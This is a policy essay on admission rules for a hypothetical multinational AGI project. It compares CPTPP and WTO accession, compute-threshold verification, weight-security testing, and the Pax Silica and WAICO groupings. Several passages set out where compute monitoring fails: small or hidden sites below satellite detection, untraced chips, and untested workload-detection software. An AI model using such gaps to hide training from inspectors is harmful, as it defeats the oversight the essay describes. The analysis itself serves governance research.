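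Since China and Taiwan applied in 2021, CPTPP members have described what they look for in an applicant. They mentioned high standards and a record of keeping trade commitments in the CPTPP's *Joint Ministerial Statement on the Occasion of the Seventh Commission Meeting* (2023), and added consensus that November. The CPTPP's *Vancouver Statement on the occasion of the eighth Commission Meeting* (2024) calls these three criteria the Auckland Principles. The 2019 procedure already required consensus and proof that an applicant could follow the rules, so the main addition appears to be the applicant's record of keeping its commitments.

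To be prepared to meet the high standards, an applicant must compare its laws with the treaty and negotiate how far to open its own markets. Its offer has to satisfy all the members. The standards can also change while it waits. The Vancouver statement warns applicants that the agreement "is not static", and members plan to finish most of their work on new rules by mid-2027.

The principle that applicants should have a record of keeping commitments covers their conduct under other treaties. This makes the dispute over China's WTO compliance relevant, but the principle sets no limit on lost cases or late reports. Members can also consider how an applicant has treated them. During a political quarrel with Australia, China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley in 2020 and Australian wine in 2021, and it removed the last of them only in 2024.

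The consensus requirement lets a member withhold its agreement for reasons unrelated to the applicant's qualifications, such as a border dispute, a competing industry or fear of offending a third country. The published rules do not require the member to give a reason.

Members have also added expectations beyond the three principles. The Vancouver statement praised the "common values" they shared with Costa Rica. An attached report described economic coercion, the use of trade to force political concessions, as incompatible with what members expect of one another. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Canada’s CPTPP Chairing Concludes as List of Aspirant Economies Grows* interpreted this as a sign that China's application would not succeed soon.

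### The queue in late 2026

| Applicant | Applied | Members opened the process | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 February 2021 | 2 June 2021 | Member since 15 December 2024 |
| China | 16 September 2021 | No | No public decision |
| Taiwan | 22 September 2021 | No | No public decision |
| Ecuador | December 2021 | No | No public decision |
| Costa Rica | August 2022 | November 2024 | Finished its talks, then refused to sign |
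| Uruguay | December 2022 | November 2025 | Talks at an advanced stage |
| Ukraine | May 2023 | No | No public decision |
| Indonesia | 2024 | November 2026 | Talks about to start |
| United Arab Emirates, Philippines | By November 2025 | November 2026 | Talks about to start |
| Cambodia, Argentina | By November 2026 | No | No public decision |

The United Kingdom went from application to membership in less than four years. China and Taiwan have waited more than five years for a decision on whether talks can even begin. The British application was easy because the country was rich, already had liberal trade rules and had no serious dispute with a member.

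The United Kingdom's entry also took effect in stages. According to *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (Alexander, 2024), the agreement would take effect between the United Kingdom and eight members on 15 December 2024, with Australia nine days later, and with the others 60 days after each had ratified. A country that ratified late therefore delayed only its own trade with the United Kingdom under the agreement. In NATO, by contrast, Turkey and Hungary could keep Sweden out of the whole alliance. An AGI project could use the CPTPP's approach for benefits that one member provides, such as computing time in its data centres, but could hardly do so for votes or shared secrets.

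CPTPP members have repeatedly passed over China and Taiwan. In their *Joint Ministerial Statement on the occasion of the Ninth Commission Meeting* (2025), they identified Uruguay, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia as in line with the Auckland Principles. They opened Uruguay's process at once. For the other three, their *Joint Ministerial Statement on Expansion, Implementation, and Cooperation* (2026) added "preparatory discussions" that did not guarantee formal talks. On 27 November 2026, members meeting in Hanoi set up working groups for all three, according to SGGP's *CPTPP launches accession talks with UAE, Indonesia, Philippines* (2026). UA.News' *CPTPP begins accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* cites a diplomat who thinks Uruguay could finish early next year.

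An applicant can also change its mind, as Costa Rica did. It completed its talks in May 2026, days before President Laura Fernández took office. On 28 October she announced that the country would not join and dismissed her trade minister. La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión* (2026) reproduces the official letter of 13 November, which thanks the members for their efforts but gives no reason for the decision. Costa Rica had waited more than two years for its talks to begin. If the members had started them as quickly as they did with the United Kingdom, Costa Rica might have signed under the government that applied.

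### Is an unanswered application an open door?

The CPTPP has an open-door rule only in the weaker sense that any economy may apply. Its members have never rejected China or Taiwan, but an applicant that receives no decision also gets no list of failings to correct and no date for a reply.

Leaving the applications unanswered has some advantages for both sides. A formal refusal would humiliate China and might provoke retaliation against the members, while a pending application gives its government a reason to keep reforming. In 2023 China began testing some stricter trade rules in five free-trade zones and on the island of Hainan. The hope of joining the CPTPP may have encouraged this, although Chinese reformers had wanted similar changes anyway. Taiwan is also better off with an unanswered application than with a refusal that Beijing could celebrate.

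The members can also plausibly object to China's application under their own rules. China's state companies and data controls would be hard to reconcile with the agreement, and its WTO record gives members reason to doubt its promises of reform. Five years of silence therefore do not prove that the members would reject China if it changed its economy. Opening a working group would help to test this, because China would have to show what it was prepared to change, and members could still refuse its terms at the end.

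Taiwan's case looks more like exclusion. Its economy is closer to meeting the CPTPP's requirements than China's, and in February 2022 it relaxed a ban on food from the area around Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, which had been an obstacle to closer trade ties with Japan. Focus Taiwan notes that Beijing has publicly opposed Taiwan's membership. Taiwanese officials also fear that China could keep Taiwan out if China joined first. Members have not said who objects to opening talks with Taiwan, so outsiders can't prove that fear of Beijing is the reason. But members have started talks with five applicants that applied after Taiwan, so slow paperwork can't explain Taiwan's wait.

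China could thus influence the accession queue without being a member, much as Russia has influenced NATO's. It has also tried to present itself as a natural participant. In June 2026, the members insisted that new initiatives require consensus. 劉 (2026), in *CPTPP擴員進程加速 菲律賓、阿聯與印尼開啟預備性談判*, interprets this as a response to a CPTPP event that China had held without their permission.

### Keeping leverage after entry

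The members' leverage over China fell in December 2001. The United States gave up its yearly decision on tariffs, and the review that replaced it carried no penalties. The other two special powers kept some pressure on China, but they expired on fixed dates whether or not China had changed.

When the end date is fixed, the incentive to reform shrinks each year. Suppose the antidumping method costs China 2 units a year for 15 years, and the reforms that would end it early cost 20. Reforming on the day of entry would save 30, so it is worthwhile. Reforming after five years would save only 20, which just covers the cost. After that, reforming would cost China more than waiting.

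An AGI project could make each new right depend on conduct instead. A new member might receive API access on entry, dedicated computing capacity after two years of clean inspections, and a full vote after five. If inspectors found an unapproved frontier training run, the member would lose its most recent right and have to earn it again. It would then have as much reason to comply in the fourth year as in the first.

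But the members could then hold Tarvonia at a lower stage forever by claiming that it had not done enough. China had this problem with market-economy status, since each importing country could decide under its own law whether China qualified. The treaty could give the decision to independent inspectors and put the burden of proof on the members after a set number of years. In the sixth year, for example, Tarvonia would receive its vote unless the inspectors had found a specific breach.

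Withdrawing rights must also be lawful and familiar. When the United States lost patience with China in 2018, it imposed broad unilateral tariffs, and China retaliated. A schedule that lists in advance what a member loses for each kind of breach would make such a fight less likely. The schedule would not help with model weights or research knowledge, which the project could never take back and so should release last, if at all.

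### When one member can block an applicant

Requiring consensus can hold up applicants even if they meet the written conditions. In the CPTPP, twelve governments must agree before a candidate can even explain its case to a working group. Similarly, Iran applied to join the WTO in 1996 but did not get a working party until 2005, after the United States dropped its objections.

A joint project could separate the decision to start talks from the decision to admit. Talks with any applicant could begin automatically after six months, with a published list of the conditions it had not met. This would take some of the core's negotiating time but would reveal no secrets. Tarvonia would learn what it had to change, and a member that wanted to keep it out for other reasons would have to say so once Tarvonia had met the conditions.

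An AGI project needs an additional rule for applicants that oppose each other. If every admission required consensus, whichever of China and Taiwan joined first could keep the other out permanently. The members could copy the Doha conference by approving both before either had a vote. They could also bar a new member from voting on anyone who had applied before it joined, which would work even if one applicant needed more time than the other.

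The core would still have a serious argument for requiring consensus at the final stage. Admitting an unreliable government to an AGI project could expose the weights, a more serious risk than the competition some industries can face when a country joins a trade agreement. One member might also have secret evidence that Tarvonia's security service worked for a rival. The treaty could let that member show its evidence to a small panel of security-cleared judges, who would decide whether it justified a refusal. Intelligence agencies would dislike this arrangement, and some founders might refuse to sign a treaty that contained it.

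## Safety and compute conditions that could be checked before entry

A joint AGI project could require an applicant to limit its training runs, supervise its AI companies and protect model weights from theft. Some of these conditions would be easier to check than others. With today's methods, inspectors could check the limits on training fairly well, but safety practice only in part. They could find weaknesses in an applicant's security but never prove that none remained. WTO members faced a similar difficulty when China joined, because they could easily check its tariffs but could hardly tell whether its officials had pressured a bank.

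| Condition | What the applicant declares | Evidence | Who could check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Its AI chips, data centres and large training runs | Chip sales records, electricity use, site visits, cloud providers' reports | The project's inspectors | Undeclared sites; models trained before entry |
| Safety practice | Its laws, regulator, model tests and incident reports | Published rules, test results, records of real cases | Outside auditors and other governments | Whether a model that passes the tests is safe |
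| Security of weights | Where the weights are and who can reach them | Staff vetting, audits, simulated attacks | Security-cleared specialists | Flaws that nobody has found; the government's own intentions |

### What a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP means

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a compute threshold for training runs because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base a rule on it directly. Compute is easier to count, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, but a project would ideally judge an applicant's training runs by how dangerous the resulting models were.

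Forethought's draft requires members to get approval for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP. If a chip in the class of Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40% of this, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then take about 29 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips for about 290 days.

Other rules use lower thresholds. For example, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plan to certify whole countries. The table applies the same assumptions to each threshold.

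| Threshold | Where it appears | Time on 100,000 chips | On 10,000 chips | On 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Forethought's draft | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | A US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's AI Act | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The plan by Trager and colleagues | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

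These times determine how small a site inspectors must be able to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that existing methods, mainly satellite images, can find most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. A site just too small to find would need more than eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors could enforce Forethought's limit even if they found only large sites. They could not enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by finding only large sites, because the same small site could exceed it in about a month.

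The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain. It comes from a single open study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that inspectors cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government has hidden.

A fixed limit also gets weaker over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability each year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, and 10,000 chips could finish it in a year. If newer chips were also four times as fast, 2,500 would be enough. The site would probably still be too small for satellites to find reliably, even though each new chip would draw more power.

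The project would therefore have to keep lowering the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports proposals to review such limits once a year or even every couple of months. Forethought's draft does not list changing the limit as a major decision, so the United States could presumably do it alone. Tarvonia might join under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and learn a year later that it had dropped to 10²⁵. The treaty could protect Tarvonia by requiring a two-thirds vote and six months' notice for each reduction.

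Developers seldom publish how much compute they use. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Forethought's limit of 10²⁷. Ansari (2026) states in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached the limit by early 2026. The limit would then restrict the leading companies immediately, but might not affect a company slightly behind them, like Tarvonia's, until its own runs grew that large.

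The treaty would also have to say which computation counts. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the long first phase of training or also the later phases that refine the model. Inspectors would have to test the model as well as count computation, because Forethought's draft allows a run only with oversight to verify that it doesn't enable the model to automate AI research to a meaningful degree.

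### How inspectors could check compute

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones outside the inspectors' control, and checking what known chips are doing. They compare eight proposals and find that most attention goes to the third task, which cannot reveal a hidden site.

A chip registry would record each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because the industry depends on a few companies, including TSMC, the three makers of high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today, with a halt in production as a last resort.

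Chips sold before the registry began are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. An owner who gathered a million untraced H100-class chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month. There is no sign that anyone has done this, and such a large cluster would be very hard to hide.

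Cloud companies could report on the customers who rent their chips. They already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. However, they don't cover data centres that a company or government owns itself, and no provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere. Checking customers' identities would take some further work.

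At a declared site, inspectors would check the operator's account of what the chips are doing against their own observations. Electricity meters give a rough picture, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. Software that combines several signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the operators in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators trying to defeat it.

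Two papers explore ways to give inspectors evidence that does not depend on the operator's word. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that feeds an Nvidia H200 chip during training, everyday use of a model and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the chip was training a model during periods declared as everyday use. The measurements come from one type of chip, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform across a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The record would be raw evidence, and inspectors would still need other methods to establish whether the computing had followed the rules.

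On-chip mechanisms are the least mature. They would count a chip's operations, or stop the chip when it reached an authorised total. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If work started now, the project could begin relying on them sometime between about 2032 and 2035. A project that admits its first applicants before then will depend on registries, visits and measurements from outside the chip.

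Ansari argues that inspectors need tamper-evident equipment, as the IAEA does, rather than tamper-proof equipment. This is a sensible standard for an entry condition. A broken seal would justify delaying Tarvonia's promotion until inspectors had an explanation, even though it would not prove that Tarvonia had trained a forbidden model.

### Testing a country's safety practice

Testing an applicant's models would be the simplest check, and the results would be useful evidence, but passing should not be enough for entry. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, researchers don't yet know how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a question can change a model's score considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills probably lacks them, but a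 high-scoring model may still be harmless in practice.

Inspectors could also examine how a country's developers respond to danger. Entry conditions could include rules that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists for an AGI project run by the US government. Technical staff would report to leadership at fixed intervals, whenever the effective compute behind a model had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Both staff and managers could call an emergency pause, and a board of experts would have legal power to stop a training run.

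Some of these rules are easy to test. In 1959 the United States set up a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, and within a year the average delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Inspectors could similarly stage a false alarm at Tarvonia's company and time how long the warning took to reach a minister. They would find it much harder to establish whether a board would stop a profitable project.

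#### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose that an International AI Organization certify states rather than companies or models. The organisation would check whether a government held its AI industry to agreed standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of airlines. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, argues that national rules are not enough because AI supply chains cross many borders.

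Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. States could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised AI hardware. *International Governance of Civilian AI* adds that both bans could be conditions for certification. Each newly certified state would then apply them to the remaining uncertified countries, so the certificate would become more valuable as more states obtained it, making it what Kölliker calls an excludable network good.

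Certifying a whole country also gives every exporter in Tarvonia a reason to want strict supervision of its one AI company, since they would all suffer if the country lost its certificate. The penalty is harsh, though, because a furniture maker could lose its foreign customers through another company's failure. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods involved AI from an uncertified country, since a chair looks the same whichever model planned its production. The plan covers only civilian AI, while an AGI project's members would worry at least as much about military systems.

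#### Grading national practice

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) shows how a project might grade governments. The index assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is based in Beijing, and a Chinese researcher and a British-based researcher co-led the work. Each country gets a grade of S (the highest), A, B, C or D on each indicator. The grades depend on stated conditions, so they are easier to dispute than an expert's general impression.

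An A for incident reporting requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to use it, and public evidence that officials have handled a real incident since 2024. An A for independent verification requires a formal assessment scheme and either continuing supervision of systems in use or published findings. Six of the 24 countries earned an A or S for incident reporting, just over 40% for independent verification, and only five for their ability to restrict how companies deploy risky systems.

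If an AGI project had required an A for incident reporting, it would have turned away three-quarters of these countries. Some of them may have had no AI incident worth reporting, which is outside a government's control. A fair condition would let applicants pass a drill instead. High-income countries scored considerably higher overall than the rest, so a project that used such grades should also help poorer applicants pay for a regulator.

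The index was not designed for deciding admissions. It gives no overall scores, warns readers not to treat it as a ranking and leaves out military AI. It also marks an arrangement as missing if researchers found no public evidence of it, which could penalise a secretive government with good rules. The project would need its own inspectors to check arrangements that a government had not published.

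### Security of weights

Forethought's draft defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack. No applicant could prove that it met this standard. Inspectors can confirm that a test attack succeeded, but a failed attack shows only that one team of testers did not get in.

Many applicants would not need to pass the strictest security checks. A member with only API access would hold no weights, so the project could reserve those checks for states that wanted their engineers to work on the system or their data centres to run it.

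Those states would need strong security services of their own. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without a government's help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. A small country with an honest government might therefore fail to qualify because it lacks the means to protect them. The core could lend it specialists, but it would then be judging defences that its own people had built.

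The project should never use real weights for the test. It could give Tarvonia a harmless model of similar size to guard for a year and pay several teams to try to steal it. Tarvonia would pass if it noticed most of the attacks and repaired each serious flaw within a set time. This would test its technical defences and the care of its staff, but not whether a future government might take the weights deliberately, so the project should withhold the weights from a new member even after it passes.

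### An entry ladder for Tarvonia

The three kinds of condition could be arranged in stages, with a few more rights at each stage. In this example, Tarvonia has 60,000 H100-class chips.

| Stage | Earliest date | Evidence required | Rights gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | On application | A list of chips, sites and large training runs; a law against unapproved runs above the threshold | Observer seat, general safety warnings, paid API access |
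| 2. Compute checked | After 6 months | A list that matches sales records; no sign of an unapproved run | Good standing, with a share of profits and cheaper API access |
| 3. Practice checked | After 18 months | A regulator with legal powers, outside tests before release, a successful emergency drill | Dedicated computing capacity; the right to speak in meetings |
| 4. Security checked | After 30 months | Vetted staff; a year of guarding the test model | A vote and posts for its engineers, but no copy of the weights |

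Suppose the sales records at the second stage show 60,500 chips, but inspectors find only 60,000. The missing 500 could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, less than 1% of the threshold, so the inspectors could reasonably let Tarvonia advance while they looked for the chips. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the same 500 chips could complete a forbidden run in 19 months, so the inspectors would have to find them before letting Tarvonia advance.

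Inspectors would also have to visit often enough to catch a run that would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would take Tarvonia about 16 months, even if it used its whole data centre and served no customers. Visits every three months, with meters running in between, should reveal the run long before it finished.

Compute comes first because inspectors can check it soonest and because the core members have most reason to fear a secret training run. At each of the first three stages, the inspectors would have 60 days to certify Tarvonia or publish a list of the conditions it had failed. The members would vote only at the last stage, when two-thirds of them could refuse it entry. A government that wanted only to use the project's models could stop at the third stage and avoid the cost of the security checks.

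Thirty months is quick compared with EU accession. If the core has a 15% chance each year of dropping its offer, the offer has a 67% chance of lasting until the final stage, compared with 44% over five years. Tarvonia would get some benefits from the first day, which makes the risk easier to accept.

### Members that fail their own conditions

An applicant could object, often correctly, that the members do not meet these conditions themselves. Seven of Forethought's nine proposed founders, all except the Netherlands and New Zealand, are in the World Internet Conference's sample. Since only six countries in the sample earned an A or S for incident reporting, at least one of the seven did not. At least two fell short on restricting risky deployments.

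The founders might also fail the compute condition. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

The obvious remedy is for members to accept the same inspections as applicants from the beginning and publish the results in the same form. A rule could also bar the project from imposing a requirement on applicants until most founders had met it. O'Keefe suggests combining expert inspections with reviews by other member states and information from governments' own intelligence services. An outsider could join the reviews too. If Tarvonia's experts helped inspect a British data centre, they would see whether the members took their own rules seriously.

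Penalties are harder to equalise because enforcement is a major decision in Forethought's draft, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. The project could also hardly expel the country that hosts half of its data centres. An automatic penalty, which needs no vote, would be more realistic. For example, a member that failed an inspection could lose its vote on new applicants until it corrected the fault.

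### Inspections that expose secrets

Even governments that meant to comply would fear that inspectors might learn how a company trains its models, who its customers are or what their armed forces compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges each checking method by how well it protects the inspected side's confidentiality and security, as well as by its cost, its false alarms and its chance of quickly catching a determined major government.

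The methods differ in how much they reveal. Counting chips reveals little beyond the size of a site. Measuring electric current can show that training is under way without revealing the training data. Repeating part of a declared run provides stronger evidence but requires access to the program and the data. Inspectors could start with the least intrusive method and use more intrusive ones only if the results did not match the declaration.

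An operator could also keep its work secret by giving up the use of some chips. In the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors who cannot verify what certain chips are doing have them switched off, then check that they stay off. Tarvonia's defence ministry might prefer losing some computing power to explaining its work.

The project could also allow every member a small number of uninspected chips. If Tarvonia kept 5,000 for secret work and the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP, those chips would need almost 16 years to complete a run of that size, so the allowance would reduce the other members' security very little. At a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chips would need only 58 days, and the project could no longer offer the allowance. As better algorithms forced the project to lower the threshold, members would have to open more of their computing to inspection, including the parts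 they most wanted to keep secret.

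## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai to spread AI technology and training and to coordinate rules. Pax Silica has several tiers and invites its participants, while WAICO has one class of member and claims to be open to every state. Neither builds AGI, but they offer some early evidence of how governments respond to tiered and open membership in AI organizations.

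### The circles of Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Heidlage and Kolluru's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* describes three levels of participation at the launch: signatories; Israel, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which took part without signing; and Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, which attended as observers. However, VOA (2026) names Israel among the first signatories.

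Some of these participants soon became signatories. The UAE joined in January 2026, along with Qatar. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and the European Commission joined at a summit in June, where American officials put the total at 22 signatories. ITIF counted 25 by August. At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

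On 15 November ten participants signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

| Circle | Size | What its members commit to | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 countries | Growth-friendly AI policy; wider use of AI | Cooperation on access to AI and digital infrastructure |
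| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains, investment security and "non-market practices" | A promise of effort to share technology; help with shipping and training |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 countries | Shared definitions of the technologies and infrastructure to protect | A part in planned working groups |

The main declaration, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is not binding and contains no voting rules, admission procedure or penalties. Its signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technologies that make up the AI economy, but the text does not define a trusted partner or provide a way for partners to complain. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) claims that members get preferred access to advanced chips, frontier AI systems and manufacturing tools, though the declaration does not guarantee access to any of these.

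Joining Pax Silica did not guarantee a country's citizens access to American AI models. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, the US Department of Commerce made the AI company Anthropic disable access to its two latest models for all foreign nationals in June, so the order covered citizens of Pax Silica's other members. A State Department representative saw no contradiction and argued that the coalition rests on both American dominance and the protection of critical technologies.

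Other benefits are more concrete but modest. In June the State Department committed $50 million to PaxPass, a platform to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. It also announced a training programme with Stanford University and an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. PaxPass resembles what Kölliker calls an excludable network good, because members can deny outsiders its faster checks and because it becomes more useful as more members ship through it.

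The San Francisco Declaration adds detail on what to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy supplies and data networks. Five proposed working groups would deal with policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and according to a footnote, some participants use the term to mean artificial intelligence. The declaration does not commit anyone to building a superintelligent system.

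No EU member signed in San Francisco, although Germany and the Netherlands had signed the main declaration. It is unclear whether they declined or the United States never asked them. If the working groups agree on common rules without them, these countries may later have to accept those rules.

Taiwan's position is also unclear. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, Taiwan and Canada had received invitations and were joining summit sessions by June, but neither had signed. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* still lists Taiwan alongside the members. Forethought's plan would keep Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Pax Silica has no such reason to exclude Taiwan, since nobody expects China to join, but its signatories may be reluctant to sign a document with Taiwan because most of them do not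 recognise it as a state.

### WAICO's open membership

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General among the guests. Eight more signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the number of founding states at 38, and his ministry gave the same number in November.

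WAICO's members come mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but notes that most have limited technological capabilities. No G7 or EU country has joined.

Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. According to a summary by the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik in the newspaper Kommersant, the organisation is limited to civilian AI, and each member has one vote on its council. The council seeks consensus and, if it can't reach it, decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and any 13 members could block it. China therefore has less than 3% of the votes, whereas the United States would hold 52% of the equity in Forethought's AGI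 project.

China has other ways to influence WAICO. It hosts the headquarters and keeps the treaty's records. According to Sytnik, the agreement does not cap any donor's share of the budget or require a public register of contributions. Members must settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Equal votes give the other members less influence if one country pays for the work and its officials help decide what is put to a vote.

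*2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (BRICS Africa Channel, 2026) lists the organisation's stated principles, including that it "shall be open to all countries". This promise has not been seriously tested, because China counts all 38 signatories as founders and none joined later as an applicant whom existing members could have refused. The wording also excludes Taiwan, which Beijing does not accept as a country.

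A government that does not want to join can ask for observer status, which the council may grant to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. Sytnik reports that Bangladesh chose to observe and that Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was considering an invitation.

#### When the agreement takes effect

China was the first state to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Russia followed later in November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it took effect on 26 November, but it may have confused the two. Tatar-inform, a Russian regional news agency, reports that the Russian government had told its foreign ministry to notify China of the acceptance, a step that normally comes before a treaty binds a state. It is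 therefore uncertain whether the agreement is in force.

At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also complained about "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions. Because it is under American sanctions, Iran has an obvious reason to value an organisation that admits it without conditions on its conduct.

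#### What a member gains

WAICO plans to train people, arrange joint research, and match countries that need AI services with suppliers. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, although only state media have given this figure.

China's most useful contribution may be its openly published models. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months. Governments can use these models without joining the organization, so they may join instead for the training, for goodwill in Beijing or for a say in future standards. Joining requires so little that even a small gain would be enough reason to do it.

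### Kazakhstan and the American letter

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement in July. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in August described it as the only country known to have joined both. It is also the only country that appears both on SESEC's list of 37 WAICO members and among 23 Pax Silica signatories named by Tom's Hardware and Jewish Insider. These sources omit one WAICO founder and at least two Pax Silica signatories, so they don't rule out another country having joined both.

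The Kazakh government broke no rule by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. Sytnik finds nothing in the WAICO agreement against it, and the Pax Silica Declaration has no clause on other memberships. But the State Department drafted a letter that would add a condition on other memberships after countries had signed. According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Reuters reported the draft on 14 August, and the recipients are the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement.

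The draft warns that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China or WAICO. Gulf Daily News reports that the State Department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents" and that the Chinese embassy objected.

The draft was undated, and the department had not sent it by late August, according to Al Manassa. It is unclear whether the department sent it later. The draft warned countries that joining the Chinese initiative could affect their current or future place in Pax Silica, but it was not a binding decision. It is therefore good evidence that some American officials wanted countries to choose between the two, but not that the US government has adopted this as policy.

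An exclusivity rule would be easier to defend in an AGI project than in either of these groups. Kazakhstan can discuss mineral supplies in one and training courses in the other without betraying either, but a state whose engineers worked on AGI in two rival projects could carry research from one to the other, even if it intended to keep its promises. The founders would need to write the rule into the treaty before anyone joined and specify which memberships it covered. Otherwise an applicant might close its laboratory to join and then learn that it also had to leave an organisation it valued.

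### Did either group persuade anyone?

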